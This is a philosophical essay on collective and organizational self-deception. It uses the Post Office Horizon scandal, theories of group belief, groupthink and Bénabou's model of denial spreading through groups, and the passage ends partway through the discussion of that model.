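# Collective and organizational self-deception

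## What does it mean to say that an organization deceived itself?

Collective self-deception occurs when a group or institution holds a belief against evidence it already has, because a desire, fear or interest distorts how its members handle that evidence. The Post Office, which runs Britain's post office counters, is a clear example. In *Horizon — Response to Challenges Regarding Systems Integrity* (2010), Rod Ismay, its head of product and branch accounting, assured senior managers that the company's accounting software, Horizon, was "robust" and that money missing from branches had been stolen. In the same document he recorded a fault in Horizon, with incidents going back to 2005, that could leave a customer's payment stuck on the details of the previous transaction.

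The Post Office held subpostmasters, who run branches under contract, responsible for shortfalls that its Horizon software showed, and some of them protested in court that the software was to blame. UK courts wrongly convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015, according to the first findings of a public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, reported in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025). The Post Office could be accused of deceiving itself or of lying, which are different accusations.

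### What self-deception is

Philosophers dispute nearly everything about self-deception, including its definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) minimally defines it as coming to hold a false belief despite evidence to the contrary, because of some motive or emotion, and possibly behaving in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. According to the philosopher Alfred Mele, a person deceives herself if her belief is false, a motive leads her to treat the relevant data in a biased way, that treatment causes the belief, and the data she has at the time better support the opposite. He later added the conditions that she consciously thinks there is a significant chance she is wrong and that she mistakes her reasoning for a properly conducted inquiry.

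Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception*, gives a less demanding account. On her view, people deceive themselves if a desire, need or anxiety, of which they are usually not clearly aware, distorts how they handle the evidence and so leads them to believe something it counts against. Without the motive, they would have read the same evidence differently. So there are four things to look for: a motive, evidence in one's possession, distorted handling of that evidence, and a resulting false or unwarranted belief.

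All four appear in Ismay's document, though not equally clearly. The company had the evidence. Besides the software fault, he listed a case from 2001 in which the Post Office paid £187,000 to settle with a dismissed subpostmistress, because her side had a report showing how Horizon could have caused the error and the company had no transaction logs to rebut it. The motive appears in his explanation of why the company had decided against an independent review. Any sign that the Post Office doubted its own system, he wrote, would halt all its criminal prosecutions and raise questions about past imprisonments. He gave other reasons, among them that no review would stop people asking "what if", but the concern about prosecutions and imprisonments has no bearing on whether the software worked.

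The distortion is clearest in how Ismay interpreted the verdicts. Since 2005, 230 criminal cases had gone to court and 169 had ended in a finding of guilt, which he took as evidence that the subpostmasters were guilty and Horizon was sound. But the verdicts were not an independent check on Horizon, because the Post Office had answered challenges to the system in court by pointing to Horizon's own transaction logs.

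The belief was false. In December 2019, The Independent reported, the High Court judge Mr Justice Fraser found that Horizon contained "bugs, errors and defects" and that there was a material risk that these had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. Whether the belief was already unwarranted in 2010 is a harder question. One rare fault, which Ismay thought had touched none of the contested prosecutions, does not prove that Horizon was showing losses that had not occurred. But it left his certainty unjustified, and Wehofsits allows for cases of this sort, in which the conflict concerns how firmly a person is entitled to be convinced. By 2019 there was much less room for doubt. Fraser described an "institutional obstinacy" that persisted, as Computer Weekly quoted him, "regardless of the weight of factual evidence to the contrary", even after experts had largely agreed that there were numerous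 bugs.

Self-deceptive beliefs need not be pleasant. Philosophers call self-deception "twisted" when people persuade themselves of something they would hate to be true, as when a jealous husband convinces himself, on scant evidence, that his wife is having an affair. The belief that so many subpostmasters were thieves can hardly have been welcome in itself, but it protected a more valuable belief, that the accounts were right.

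### Lies, errors and gambles

A person who lies to others does not believe what she tells them, or at least is not convinced of it, and intends them to believe it. Self-deception requires neither this lack of belief nor the intention to convince others. Lying and self-deception can both occur in one organization, and the inquiry's findings are consistent with both. Williams concluded that a number of Post Office employees, senior and junior, "knew or, at the very least should have known" that the older version of Horizon was capable of error, while the company "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". A manager who knew this and told a court otherwise was lying, but one who should have known and did not may have deceived himself or may only have been careless.

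Honest error lacks the motive that self-deception requires. For some years the Post Office blamed the sticking payments on a particular version of barcode scanner. Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, then investigated and advised that the software was the cause, and Ismay passed the correction on. Nothing in his account suggests that anyone had needed the scanners to be at fault. People had drawn a wrong conclusion and gave it up when they got better information. Tiredness and misleading evidence often cause such errors, which Wehofsits expressly excludes from self-deception.

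Part of the same episode was plain ignorance. While the company still suspected the scanners, it did not know which other branches had the same version, so it could not single out those branches. It had no evidence on this point to mishandle. Ignorance can also be deliberate. The philosopher Richard Holton imagines someone who readily admits to avoiding certain data because they would upset a belief she cherishes. He calls her willfully ignorant but not self-deceived, since she makes no mistake about what she is doing.

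Wishful thinking is closest to self-deception, because a motive drives it too. A publisher that badly needs a success might print a hundred thousand copies of a first novel, with no sales figures or reviews pointing either way. Its directors believe more than they have grounds for, but they have no contrary evidence to dismiss. If bookshops then report weak orders and the directors explain the reports away, they are deceiving themselves. Not everyone draws the line there. Some philosophers think that self-deceivers act on an intention to deceive themselves, and that this intention separates them from wishful thinkers. Among those who don't require the intention, some say that the self-deceiver must recognize the contrary evidence, whereas Mele requires only that they possess more of it than the wishful thinker does. Mele's version suits organizations well, since a company's files may hold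 evidence whose importance nobody there has recognized. It also raises the question of whose possession counts when one office holds the file and another makes the decision.

Finally, an organization can gamble deliberately without holding a faulty belief. An oil company may drill a well that its own geologists give a one in five chance of success, because a strike would pay for many dry holes. If the well is dry, the directors have lost money on a risk they understood. They would be deceiving themselves only if, between the geologists' estimate and the drilling, they had come to regard the oil as practically certain without learning anything new.

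### One mind and several

Individual self-deception has long looked paradoxical to philosophers because they modeled it on one person deceiving another. If A deceives B, A knows that a claim is false and intentionally gets B to believe it. If A and B are the same person, she must believe both the claim and its negation, which Mele calls the static paradox. She must also trick herself without noticing, since a trick rarely works on someone who has seen through it. This is the dynamic paradox. The philosopher Sissela Bok compared the self-deceiver to Baron Münchhausen, the teller of tall tales who claimed he could lift himself by his own hair.

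Philosophers avoid this problem in two main ways. Some divide the mind into parts or stretch the process over time. Over time, for example, an official might destroy the records of her misconduct, expecting to forget that she did so, and a year later sincerely believe the doctored file. Others, including Mele, reject the comparison with lying. On their view, being deceived is simply believing something false, and a motive can cause this by biasing how a person handles evidence, without any inner deceiver.

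Self-deception is less paradoxical in a group than in one person, because different people can hold the conflicting beliefs. It is easier to imagine one department of a company believing a claim and another believing its denial than to imagine one mind believing both in full awareness. *Reality check* (Moore, 2020) makes this point in discussing the political philosopher Anna Elisabetta Galeotti, who describes how the work of self-deception can spread across a leader's circle, so that nobody has to go through every step. The leader's career depends on something being true. Advisers eager to please look for evidence in favor of a plan that fits the leader's wish. The leader likes the plan, and the advisers take this approval as a further sign that the plan is good. Colleagues with doubts see what looks like agreement and keep quiet.

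When the deceiver and the deceived are different people within an organization, whether the case differs from ordinary lying depends on whether anyone knowingly passes on a falsehood. In Galeotti's sequence, nobody needs to do so. Each person's judgment is slightly biased, for reasons they may be only dimly aware of, and the biases add up. If one department knowingly gives the board false figures, it is lying to the board, and the company is deceiving itself only figuratively, if at all.

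"The group deceived itself" can mean two things. On the summative account, a group believes something only when most or all of its members do, so the sentence means that many members deceived themselves. On the non-summative account, a group can hold a belief that most of its members do not, so the group itself can be self-deceived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the second reading with NASA's belief that certain seals on the space shuttle were safe, which one might attribute to the agency even if most of its staff thought otherwise. Philosophers have written little directly about collective self-deception, and those who do can easily confuse the two readings. Moore argues that Galeotti does this by distributing the steps of self-deception among different people, as if the group were the self-deceiver, and then ending with a belief that everyone shares.

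Ismay's document shows why the distinction matters. According to Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report*, he agreed at the public inquiry that his task had been to present "one side of the coin", and said he had understood it as a request to list the reasons for assurance. Someone who lists those reasons because his employer wants them need not be deceiving himself. Yet he introduced the document as an "objective, internal review", and a manager who took that description at face value would have gained untested confidence. On the summative reading, we would have to ask whether Ismay and each of his readers deceived themselves. On the other reading, it might be enough that the company asked a slanted question and treated the reply as an answer to a fair one. *Institutional self-deception*, a philosophy thesis from Rhodes University in South Africa, goes further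 and proposes that an institution can be self-deceived even if none of its members are, though most summativists would call that a metaphor.

The two readings differ most clearly in cases of pluralistic ignorance, where most members privately doubt something but each wrongly thinks the others accept it. Suppose that twelve managers review a project and nine of them doubt that it will finish on time. Each of the nine hears no objection, concludes that he is the only doubter and says nothing, and his silence helps to mislead the other eight. The managers then confirm the deadline. On the summative account, the group does not believe that the project will finish on time, since three quarters of its members do not. On the non-summative account, it may well believe this, because the deadline is recorded in the minutes and built into the budget. Pluralistic ignorance is not in itself self-deception.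 Each doubter is wrong about his colleagues' opinions because their silence misleads him, which can happen without any wish or fear biasing his judgment.

### Which groups can hold a belief

The non-summative reading makes more sense for some kinds of group than for others. Some groups are mere collections, such as all the students in a country or everyone who owns a bicycle. The claim that students find tuition too high is about most students, not about a separate entity called "the students". If many of them deceive themselves about something, each does so separately.

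In a loose community, such as neighbors, members of a profession or the public of a country, people talk to one another, copy one another and see the same news, so they help sustain one another's beliefs. The encyclopedia gives the example of consumers who know in a general way that exploited workers make many of their goods, but who reassure one another that the suffering is exaggerated or has nothing to do with their own shopping. Such a community, however, has no procedure for settling what it thinks and no one who can speak for it.

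An organized group, such as a company, a committee or a court, can vote, sign, delegate and keep records, and so arrive at a position that binds its members whatever they think in private. Even a jury that sits for a week is organized in this sense, while the public of a centuries-old nation is not, although its government is. Phrases such as "the country refused to see it" hide this difference, so it helps to check whether they refer to a cabinet that had the reports or to millions of people who had at most seen the newspapers.

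The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy limits what counts as self-deception. If people's surroundings are so contaminated that contrary evidence is out of their reach, they are mistaken, or other people have deceived them, but they have not deceived themselves. A juror who convicted a subpostmaster on Horizon's figures, and never heard of a fault in the software, is an example. The limit is harder to apply inside an organization that contaminated its own surroundings. Suppose the managers who dismissed the contrary evidence retire, and their successors learn about Horizon from the reassuring papers while the others sit in an archive. None of the successors is self-deceived, since each believes what the available papers support. If the company is still self-deceived, then the evidence and the motive must belong to it in some way that does not depend on the minds of the people now in charge.

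## Can a group be self-deceived when its members are not?

The Post Office successors who learn about Horizon from reassuring papers are a hard case for any theory of group belief. If a company's beliefs are only those of its staff, then the company is honestly misinformed when all its staff are. But if a company can hold beliefs that its staff don't, it may still be deceiving itself after everyone who dismissed the evidence has left.

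Members can be free of self-deception in two ways. They may hold the false belief innocently, as these successors do, or they may not hold it at all, like the managers who privately doubted a deadline and confirmed it anyway. Some theories of group belief allow only one of these cases.

### Counting heads

The philosopher Anthony Quinton defended the summative account in the 1970s. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a statement about what a group believes is an indirect way of talking about its members, and the group's own belief is only a metaphor. Summativists disagree about whether all, most or some of the members must share the belief, but on every version a group cannot be self-deceived unless enough of its members are.

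The view that a group's beliefs depend only on how many of its members share them is probably right for crowds and publics. It fits organizations less well because it ignores who holds which job. In *Critical Notice*, Ball imagines a company whose chief executive accepts a claim that a junior employee rejects. If the two swap jobs and keep their opinions, the company has the same members with the same beliefs, yet it might well have believed the claim before the swap and not after it. The number of members who accept the claim can't explain this difference, because the swap doesn't change it.

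Ball's example shows that some members' opinions matter more than others', but not that a group can believe what none of its members believes. A jury is a better example of that. The Philosophers' Magazine's *When do groups know* describes jurors who do not believe that a defendant is innocent, because they have heard hearsay evidence against him. If the court's rules exclude hearsay, they may still have to acquit him, and the jury then holds a view that no juror shares. A summativist can reply that the jury has only decided to acquit, and that deciding is not believing. This reply has some force for a jury, which disbands after its verdict, but less for a company, which goes on to build, sell and plan based on what it has decided.

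### Binding one another

Margaret Gilbert explains group belief through joint commitment. The members of a board jointly commit to a belief when each openly shows readiness to uphold it as a member of the board, and all know that the others have done the same. They then owe it to one another to speak and act, as a board, as if the belief were true, whatever they privately think. The board might even commit itself to believing whatever the chief executive recommends, and it could then believe a recommendation that no director personally agrees with.

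This allows for a self-deceived group whose members are not deceived. The board could commit itself to a false belief, despite the evidence it has, because its members are also jointly committed to some goal that the truth would threaten. Gilbert suggests that a shared commitment to profit can lead executives to lose sight of moral limits they used to respect. This example doesn't quite fit, though, because the executives have changed their own minds too.

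The philosopher Jennifer Lackey thinks the joint acceptance account makes group belief far too easy to arrange. In a piece for Oxford University Press, she describes a lightly fictionalized Philip Morris. Every director knows and believes the evidence that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer. Because so much money is at stake, they openly agree that the company's official position will be that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful, and the company prints this in its advertisements. Anyone would call the advertisements lies. But a speaker lies only if what she says differs from what she believes, and if joint acceptance is enough for belief, the directors' agreement makes the company believe its own advertisements.

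The result is just as odd if we ask about self-deception. The company would have a false belief, a financial motive and plenty of contrary evidence, so it would seem to be deceiving itself, but its directors are deceiving everyone else. In another version of the case, which The Philosophers' Magazine also describes, each member of the company knows the evidence but they will not jointly accept that smoking is dangerous. If a group possesses only the evidence that its members have jointly accepted, this company has no contrary evidence to mishandle, so it is merely ignorant rather than self-deceived.

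Lackey's objection succeeds against any account on which members' agreement to a statement is enough for the group to believe it. A defender of joint commitment could answer by also requiring that members rely on the claim in their work together. Suppose the directors set aside money for lawsuits by dying smokers. Then they rely on the claim that smoking kills when they plan, and the official position is just what they tell the public.

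### A board that outvotes its members

Groups can also end up with beliefs that their members reject even when nobody is trying to mislead anyone. Suppose a company's safety board has three reviewers, Ada, Ben and Cara, and its rules count a product as safe if the test was valid and showed no defect. The reviewers vote as follows.

| | The test is valid | The test shows no defect | The product is safe |
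|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cara | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each reviewer is consistent, but by majority vote the group accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and Christian List and Philip Pettit made it central to their book *Group Agency* (2011). As Moen explains in *Redundant Group Agency*, they think a group must resolve the inconsistency to function as an agent at all.

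If the board votes on the premises and lets the conclusion follow, it will hold that the product is safe, although only Ada thinks so. If it votes on the conclusion alone, it will reject the product but have no settled view about whether the problem was the test or the product. The reviewers could also talk it over until their votes fit together. List and Pettit prefer methods that let a group give reasons for its conclusions, and they argue that such a group has a mind of its own in a modest sense. It consists only of its members, but we can't infer its beliefs from theirs.

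When members divide the work, a group can reach a conclusion that none of them believes. Suppose that a methods team decides whether a product test was valid and a data team decides whether it showed a defect. The methods team thinks the test was valid but sees a defect in the results. The data team sees no defect but doubts the test. If the company gives each team the last word on its own question, it concludes that the product is safe, although nobody on either team believes this.

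So far, this isn't self-deception. Nobody on Ada's board wants the product to pass, and the board's conclusion may even be more reasonable than Ben's or Cara's. Suppose that each reviewer is right four times in five on each question, that they err independently, and that both answers were equally likely beforehand. In a vote of two to one, one of the yes votes cancels the no, leaving an 80 percent chance that the majority is right. The same is true of the other question, so the chance that both premises are true is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. Ben, relying on his judgment alone, would put it at 16 percent. A board that calls a product safe on a 64 percent chance has set its standards too low, but that is a different fault from believing against the evidence.

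### Lackey's alternative, and what it misses

Lackey's own theory, the group agent account, ties a group's beliefs to those of its members. A group believes a claim if and only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and the bases of their beliefs, added together, are not substantively incoherent. Operative members are the people whose views and decisions settle what the group does. Two directors might both think a plant is safe, one because engineers have replaced an old valve, the other because the old valve is still there and has never failed. Their reasons contradict each other, so the directors could not act on them as a body.

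Lackey's theory gives the right answer about the tobacco company. Its directors believe that smoking is dangerous, for the same coherent reasons, so the company believes it too and its advertisements are lies. The theory also implies that the two specialist teams have no group belief that their product is safe. Ball argues that the theory isn't really summative, since it depends on how members' reasons fit together and on who occupies which position. But it still implies that a group cannot believe what none of its operative members believes. If Lackey is right, a group can be self-deceived when its members are not only if operative members hold the false belief but their own motives did not produce it.

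Pluralistic ignorance is a problem for Lackey's account. In a variant of the tobacco case, every director secretly thinks the science is wrong. Each is afraid of losing his seat, so in meetings they all talk as if they accepted the evidence, and together they decide to hide it from the public. Lackey's two conditions imply that the company believes smoking is safe and that its denials are therefore sincere. Yet the directors have agreed on a plan to lie, and their joint actions make sense only on the assumption that smoking is dangerous. Lackey herself thinks that group beliefs must be able to play a part in the group's deliberations, but the directors' private opinions cannot, because no one will voice them.

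A supporter of Lackey could reply that the company is wrong about its own beliefs, as people sometimes are. Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, accepts that her theory has this consequence and follows it further. Suppose a drug company's board knows from confidential tests that its opioid pill is dangerous once someone crushes the coating. A reporter asks the company's spokesperson whether the pill is safe. She hasn't seen the tests, so she makes her best guess and says that it is. The company has said something it doesn't believe, but it doesn't realize this yet because the board hasn't heard the answer. If each director also wrongly supposes that the others think the pill is safe, the company may go on misjudging its own belief even after they have all read the transcript.

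On this view, a company's beliefs depend on its board, but its spokesperson can speak for it without knowing what the board thinks. If the company's intentions can also arise without most members' awareness, it could intend to deceive an audience that includes itself. Hyska compares this to the psychoanalytic idea that one part of a mind deceives another. In an individual, that idea requires hidden mental compartments, which many philosophers find fanciful, but an organization really is divided into parts, with separate offices and email lists.

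But the conclusion depends on a condition that Lackey may not be able to accept. She holds that a group can do something independently of its members' own states only where one person can authorize another to do it for her. A lawyer can speak for me, for example, but can't believe something for me. Hyska thinks that nobody can intend on another's behalf either, so by Lackey's own principle a group's intentions should come from its members. Even if Lackey finds a way around this, the lie would deceive the company only about what it believes. The directors would still know that the pill is dangerous, so Hyska's company would be mistaken about its own beliefs but would not have deceived itself about its product.

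I think the pluralistic-ignorance objection does more damage to Lackey's theory, because a belief that never affects what a group does explains nothing about the group. Together, the objection and the original tobacco case suggest that we can tell what a group believes by looking at what its members rely on when they reason and act together. In both versions of the case, the directors rely on the claim that smoking is dangerous. Managers who budget for a deadline are relying on it, even if most of them privately doubt it. A company that cancels further testing because its board voted that a product is safe believes, in the sense that matters here, that the product is safe.

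### Adding a motive

For the safety board to be self-deceived, then, its company must rely on the verdict, and some interest must have biased the procedure that produced it. The bias may lie in the voting rule itself. If a majority of reviewers thinks a product is safe, that same majority accepts every premise, so the product passes whether the board votes on the premises or on the conclusion. But a product can also pass a vote on the premises when most reviewers think it unsafe, as Ada's board shows. Voting on the premises can therefore only make such a board more lenient. Longer checklists make the effect worse. If five reviewers each object to a different item on a checklist of five requirements, every item passes by four votes to one, and the product goes on sale although all five think it unsafe.

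Now suppose the company's managers are under pressure to launch. Whenever a product fails its review, they ask whether the voting rule was fair, and sometimes they change it, but they see no reason to ask when a product passes. Nobody plans to weaken the reviews, and there is a sensible argument for each change. After ten years the company has a long checklist and a rule that reviewers vote on it item by item. New reviewers who know none of this history then join. They vote honestly, their objections go into the file, and the company announces that its product is safe.

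This case has all the parts of self-deception. The company relies on a false belief, and the evidence against it is in the company's own files. The company's desire to launch products shaped the procedure that kept this evidence from counting. None of the reviewers is self-deceived, since none of them thinks the product is safe. The managers were biased about which voting rule was fair, but they may never have formed an opinion about this product. If they had copied the same rule from a textbook with no launch in mind, the same votes would have produced an honest mistake. A manager who chose the rule because she knew it would let bad products through would have been deceiving her colleagues.

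Zsámboki (2024), in *Organisational self-deception*, a master's thesis from Radboud University, also looks for conditions at the level of the group. There must be a group-level desire, the desire must distort how members handle evidence, and the group must end up with some tendencies to act as though the claim were true and some to act as though it were false. One of his examples resembles the safety board. A communications department routinely picks out good news for its press releases, and someone later uses the releases as material for the annual performance report. The company ends up with a flattering picture of itself that no one intended. His example of a group-level desire, an executive team that wants the company to look healthy to investors, is less convincing, because the executives surely want this as individuals too.

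The voting case suggests a less mysterious kind of group motive, an interest that remains in a company's rules and rewards when the people change. It still comes from people, because someone wrote the rules and someone benefits from them, but it can exist even if no current board member shares it.

### Steps taken by different people

Anna Elisabetta Galeotti describes how a motive can spread through a group without any such rule. In the individual case, someone who wants a claim to be true becomes anxious when she meets evidence against it. She deliberately goes over the evidence again to settle the matter, but her wish biases each step, and she arrives at a comforting belief that she never set out to produce. Galeotti calls this an invisible-hand explanation, after the way buyers and sellers produce market prices that none of them intended. In political groups, she argues, different people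 can supply the wish, the worry and the biased search for reassurance. She has applied the idea to decisions about war.

Alfred Moore argues in *Reality check* that confusing collective self-deception with a belief everyone shares hides an interesting feature of her account, which is that a group might be self-deceived when many of its members are not, if no single person has to go through all the steps. The confusion also keeps her from asking whether one person's self-deception might resist the group's. A stubborn adviser with his own pet theory could usefully obstruct the group's self-deception.

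Galeotti's reply, *Political Self-Deception revisited* (2020), emphasizes power. Members need not share a motive, because everyone is afraid of losing the leader's favor. Each comes to care more about his place in the group than about the decision, so being wrong about the decision matters less to him and he checks less carefully. The result, she says, has "supervenient properties", such as an illusion of invulnerability, which depend on the members but belong to the whole. She rejects the hopeful idea about the stubborn adviser because anyone with doubts in such a group is unlikely to voice them effectively.

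Galeotti may well be right about the adviser, but the rest of her reply does not answer Moore. She still says that the belief ends up "collectively shared", and an illusion of invulnerability could just be a feeling that each member has. Her account supports a narrower claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that other people's support cannot be the main cause of a self-deceptive belief. If it is, those people have unintentionally misled the believer, who has not deceived herself. So an adviser who accepts the leader's plan purely because his colleagues seem sure of it is not self-deceived. If there were several such advisers, everyone in the room might hold the false belief though few or none had deceived themselves. This is the innocent way for a group to be self-deceived when its members are not, and describing it requires the group-level reading that Moore wants Galeotti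 to separate out.

*Institutional self-deception*, the thesis from Rhodes University, makes a more general version of Moore's complaint. It argues that existing explanations of group self-deception usually come down to either certain key people deceiving themselves or most members sharing one self-deceptive belief. The first description fits cases with a dominant leader, and the second fits Galeotti's ending. The thesis holds that an institution can deceive itself without any such members, so it concludes that prevention should concentrate on structure and procedures. That is clearly good advice for the safety board, because the company could replace all five reviewers with more careful people and the product would still pass as long as each objected to a different item.

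### Do we need the group at all?

Moen doubts that there is anything left for a group's mind to explain. List and Pettit, like many who believe in group agents, rely on Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which treats something as an agent if we can best predict what it will do by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts on them sensibly. People playing against a chess computer assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, because nobody could follow its circuits fast enough. When a machine breaks, they look at its parts instead. If someone has spilled water on a keyboard, they can't predict which key has stopped working from knowing what a keyboard is for.

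Moen argues that groups routinely break in this way because their members vote strategically. Ben, on the safety board, thinks that the test was valid but that it showed a defect. If he votes honestly, the product passes. If he votes that the test was invalid, he and Cara form a majority, the board rejects the test, and the product fails. Ben gets the result he wants, and the board now holds that a good test was invalid, which only Cara believes. To predict this, we have to know what Ben wants, not just what a sensible board would conclude from the evidence.

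In Moen's example, a political party votes on whether greenhouse gases cause global warming. All its members believe that they do. But two thirds of them oppose cutting emissions, and because the party will base its policy on its answers, they vote that greenhouse gases do not cause warming. The party has now adopted a claim that every member rejects, against evidence they all have, because most of them dislike what follows from the truth. Moen thinks the members are misrepresenting their opinions, and that treating the party as a believer hides this, even though the party appears to be self-deceived without any self-deceived members.

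List and Pettit recognize that strategic voting is a problem. Members would have no reason to vote dishonestly if the group could decide each question separately, and if a member who switched to supporting a claim could never cause the group to reject it. But questions are often connected, and then the only rules that meet both conditions are unattractive, such as letting one member dictate. So they hope that members can learn to care more about getting the reasons right than about getting their way. Moen replies that a theory meant to explain real groups can't depend on members being so well behaved.

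Moen is right that we need to look at individuals to see how the party came to its position, but the position can still explain what happens afterward. A year later, a researcher who wasn't at the vote drafts the party's energy plan from its platform, and candidates learn their answers from the plan. Knowing the party's position helps much more in predicting what they will write and say than knowing what the original members thought in private. Moen accepts that treating groups as agents sometimes works and claims only that it is less reliable than treating people that way, which is a much weaker claim than his title suggests.

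Failing to follow the evidence doesn't show that something isn't an agent either. If it did, nobody who deceived herself would be an agent. Moen replies by imagining Linda, who ignores the evidence on warming because she doesn't want to consume less, and points out that she, unlike the party, has no smaller agents inside her casting strategic votes. This difference matters for blame, since we could question the party's members and hold them to account one by one, but it doesn't show that a party cannot believe something.

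Still, the party isn't self-deceived on the day of the vote, because its members know the answer is false and are using it as a tactic. The party becomes self-deceived only later, if people who take the platform at face value rely on it and the party keeps turning evidence away because of the consequences of accepting it. The same applies to the Post Office successors. Suppose one of them finds the old file in the archive and takes it to her managers. If they read it fairly and change their minds, the company was only mistaken. But suppose she runs into a rule that only the department defending the prosecutions may question Horizon, and that department adopted the rule years ago to protect its cases. Then the company was still deceiving itself when she opened the file, though she and her colleagues were not.

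## How does one person's denial spread to others?

A rule that keeps evidence out can outlast everyone who wrote it, but much denial spreads from person to person without any such rule, even between just two people.

The philosopher William Ruddick complained in 1988 of a "serious individualistic bias" in discussions of self-deception (quoted in Wehofsits). He described what he called joint self-deception, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a woman who has cancer. She is afraid of dying, so she dwells on every sign that she might recover and discounts the many signs that she won't. A friend who loves her shares her fear and comes to the same hopeful belief in the same way. Seeing the other's hope makes it easier for each of them to go on hoping. Neither is lying, and both had the evidence and a motive for misreading it, so neither simply picked up a false belief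 from the other.

People can also share a self-deceptive belief without helping each other believe it. Two strangers might each decide that climate change is a minor problem because they would hate to give up flying. The philosopher Roy Dings thinks that self-deception is social only when a person uses others as a means to it, either by seeking out people who agree with her or by getting the people around her to agree. A student unsettled by an environmental science class might start spending time with people who think the danger is exaggerated. Or she might bring her existing friends around to that view by withholding information, misleading them unintentionally, or lying. Dings imagines Eleanor, who drops the names of well-known authors into conversation and takes the admiration she gets as evidence that she is highly intellectual.

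Wehofsits points out that the more clearly Eleanor knows she is fooling her listeners, the less their praise can reassure her, so her method works better if she already half believes in her own learning. Insincerity is more useful when it comes from the listeners. Wehofsits describes a despotic boss who lets his staff know that he wants to hear how brilliant he is. They depend on his goodwill, so they tell him, and their praise helps him deceive himself even though they don't believe it.

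Dings's account fits less well when people did not have to choose their company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in a community where everyone already agrees, people shield one another from threatening evidence just by being there, and it can be hard to tell who is using whom.

### Spirals

The philosopher Szanto (2017), in *Collaborative Irrationality, Akrasia, and Groupthink*, asks what happens when such influences reinforce one another. They can arise even between people with little connection. A doctor who acts optimistic during an appointment can help a dying patient misjudge his condition. Professional cyclists who are friends and who all dope might tell one another that nobody gets caught, without agreeing on a policy. The members of a bank's risk unit are more closely connected. If they jointly play down risks they have acknowledged, they are pursuing a common goal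 and can divide the work.

The psychologist Irving Janis gave the name groupthink to what happens when a close-knit group's striving for agreement displaces critical judgment. Szanto takes his main example from Janis, a clinic's group for people trying to stop smoking. At one meeting a man announced that he had stopped. The others treated him as an outsider. Two of them argued that smoking was an almost incurable addiction, and the group agreed. Eventually the man declared that he had gone back to two packs a day and would not try again until after the last session, and the others applauded.

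Szanto calls this a "collaborative spiraling of irrationality". The members' attachment to the group led the man to give up on quitting, which reassured them that quitting was impossible. That reassurance strengthened both the attachment and the smoking.

Only some of this is self-deception. The man knew what he was doing, since he said he had learned that he could not both attend the meetings and keep trying to stop, and he chose the meetings. Philosophers call this akrasia, acting against one's own better judgment. The other members are better candidates for self-deception, because a man who had stopped was evidence against their belief, and they removed that evidence instead of changing the belief. This is a single anecdote, though, and Szanto adapted some of its details. It doesn't show how much the members' beliefs changed and how much they just wanted to keep their friends.

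### Denial without reassurance

The economist Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, built a mathematical model in which denial spreads although nobody persuades, flatters or presses anyone. The members of a company, an army unit or some other joint project all receive the same news about its prospects. The news is good with probability q and bad otherwise. They then decide whether to keep putting effort into the project, and later each receives

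payoff = θ × [(1 − k) × own effort + k × average effort of the others].

Here θ is what effort on the project is worth, which is higher after good news (θH) than after bad (θL), and k is the share of a member's fortunes that depends on the others. (Bénabou writes 1 − α for k.)

Two further assumptions make denial possible. First, while people wait for the result, they feel hope or dread in proportion to the payoff they expect. Second, after bad news they can either accept it or deny it, by ignoring it, explaining it away or forgetting it, so that they later remember the news as good. Denial causes some mental strain and leads people to waste effort on a project that is no longer worth it. It also comforts them only partly, because they know their own habits. Someone who always denies bad news can learn nothing from remembering good news, so she falls back on the odds she started with.

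Whether denial spreads depends on whether θL, the value of effort to the group after bad news, is positive or negative. If it is negative, every deluded colleague who presses on adds to the losses a realist must expect, which makes the news harder to face and denial more tempting. If it is positive, deluded colleagues' effort reduces those losses and makes the truth easier to bear. Bénabou calls this pattern the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

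### Two partners

In a simplified example with invented numbers, Dora and Emil own a restaurant together, and their landlord has written to say that the rent will double. A partner who ignores the letter loses 1 and keeps ordering expensive equipment, which eventually costs the other partner 4. Dreading a loss is half as bad as the loss itself, so a partner who expects to lose 4 suffers 2 of dread now.

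If Emil denies the news, Dora has 2 of dread to live with and can escape it for 1, so she denies it too. If Emil faces the facts, she has no loss to dread and would be paying 1 for nothing, so she faces them as well. These are her total costs:

| | Emil faces the facts | Emil denies |
|---|---|---|
| Dora faces the facts | 0 | 6 (loss of 4, dread of 2) |
| Dora denies | 1 | 5 (loss of 4, denial cost of 1) |

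Emil faces the same costs as Dora, so there are two stable outcomes. Both partners can face the facts, at no cost to either, or both can deny them, at a cost of 5 each. If both are in denial, neither gains by facing the facts alone, because that would raise their own cost from 5 to 6. If Dora isn't sure what Emil will do, she will deny the news whenever she thinks he is more likely than not to deny it.

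Emil's denial gives Dora no evidence that the rent will stay the same, since she knows he read the same letter. It only gives her more to dread. So she is still deceiving herself, and not just picking up his mistake. She isn't using Emil for reassurance either, so it is doubtful whether Dings would count her self-deception as social, though she would not have deceived herself without him.

Now suppose that one partner's denial helps the other. The higher rent will cost Dora 4 whatever she does, but a partner who ignores the letter works such long and cheerful hours that he wins back 3 of it for her. If Emil faces the facts, denial would spare Dora 2 units of dread in exchange for a loss of 1, so she is tempted to deny. If Emil denies, she expects to lose only 1, which causes her half a unit of dread. That is less than she would lose by denying, so she faces the facts.

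The illustration leaves out something that is in Bénabou's full model. Bad news is unwelcome even among realists, so some pull toward denial remains whatever the others do. For both outcomes to be stable, the harm that others' delusions cause has to outweigh this general pull. Bénabou's condition is

(1 − q) × (θH − θL) < k × (−θL).

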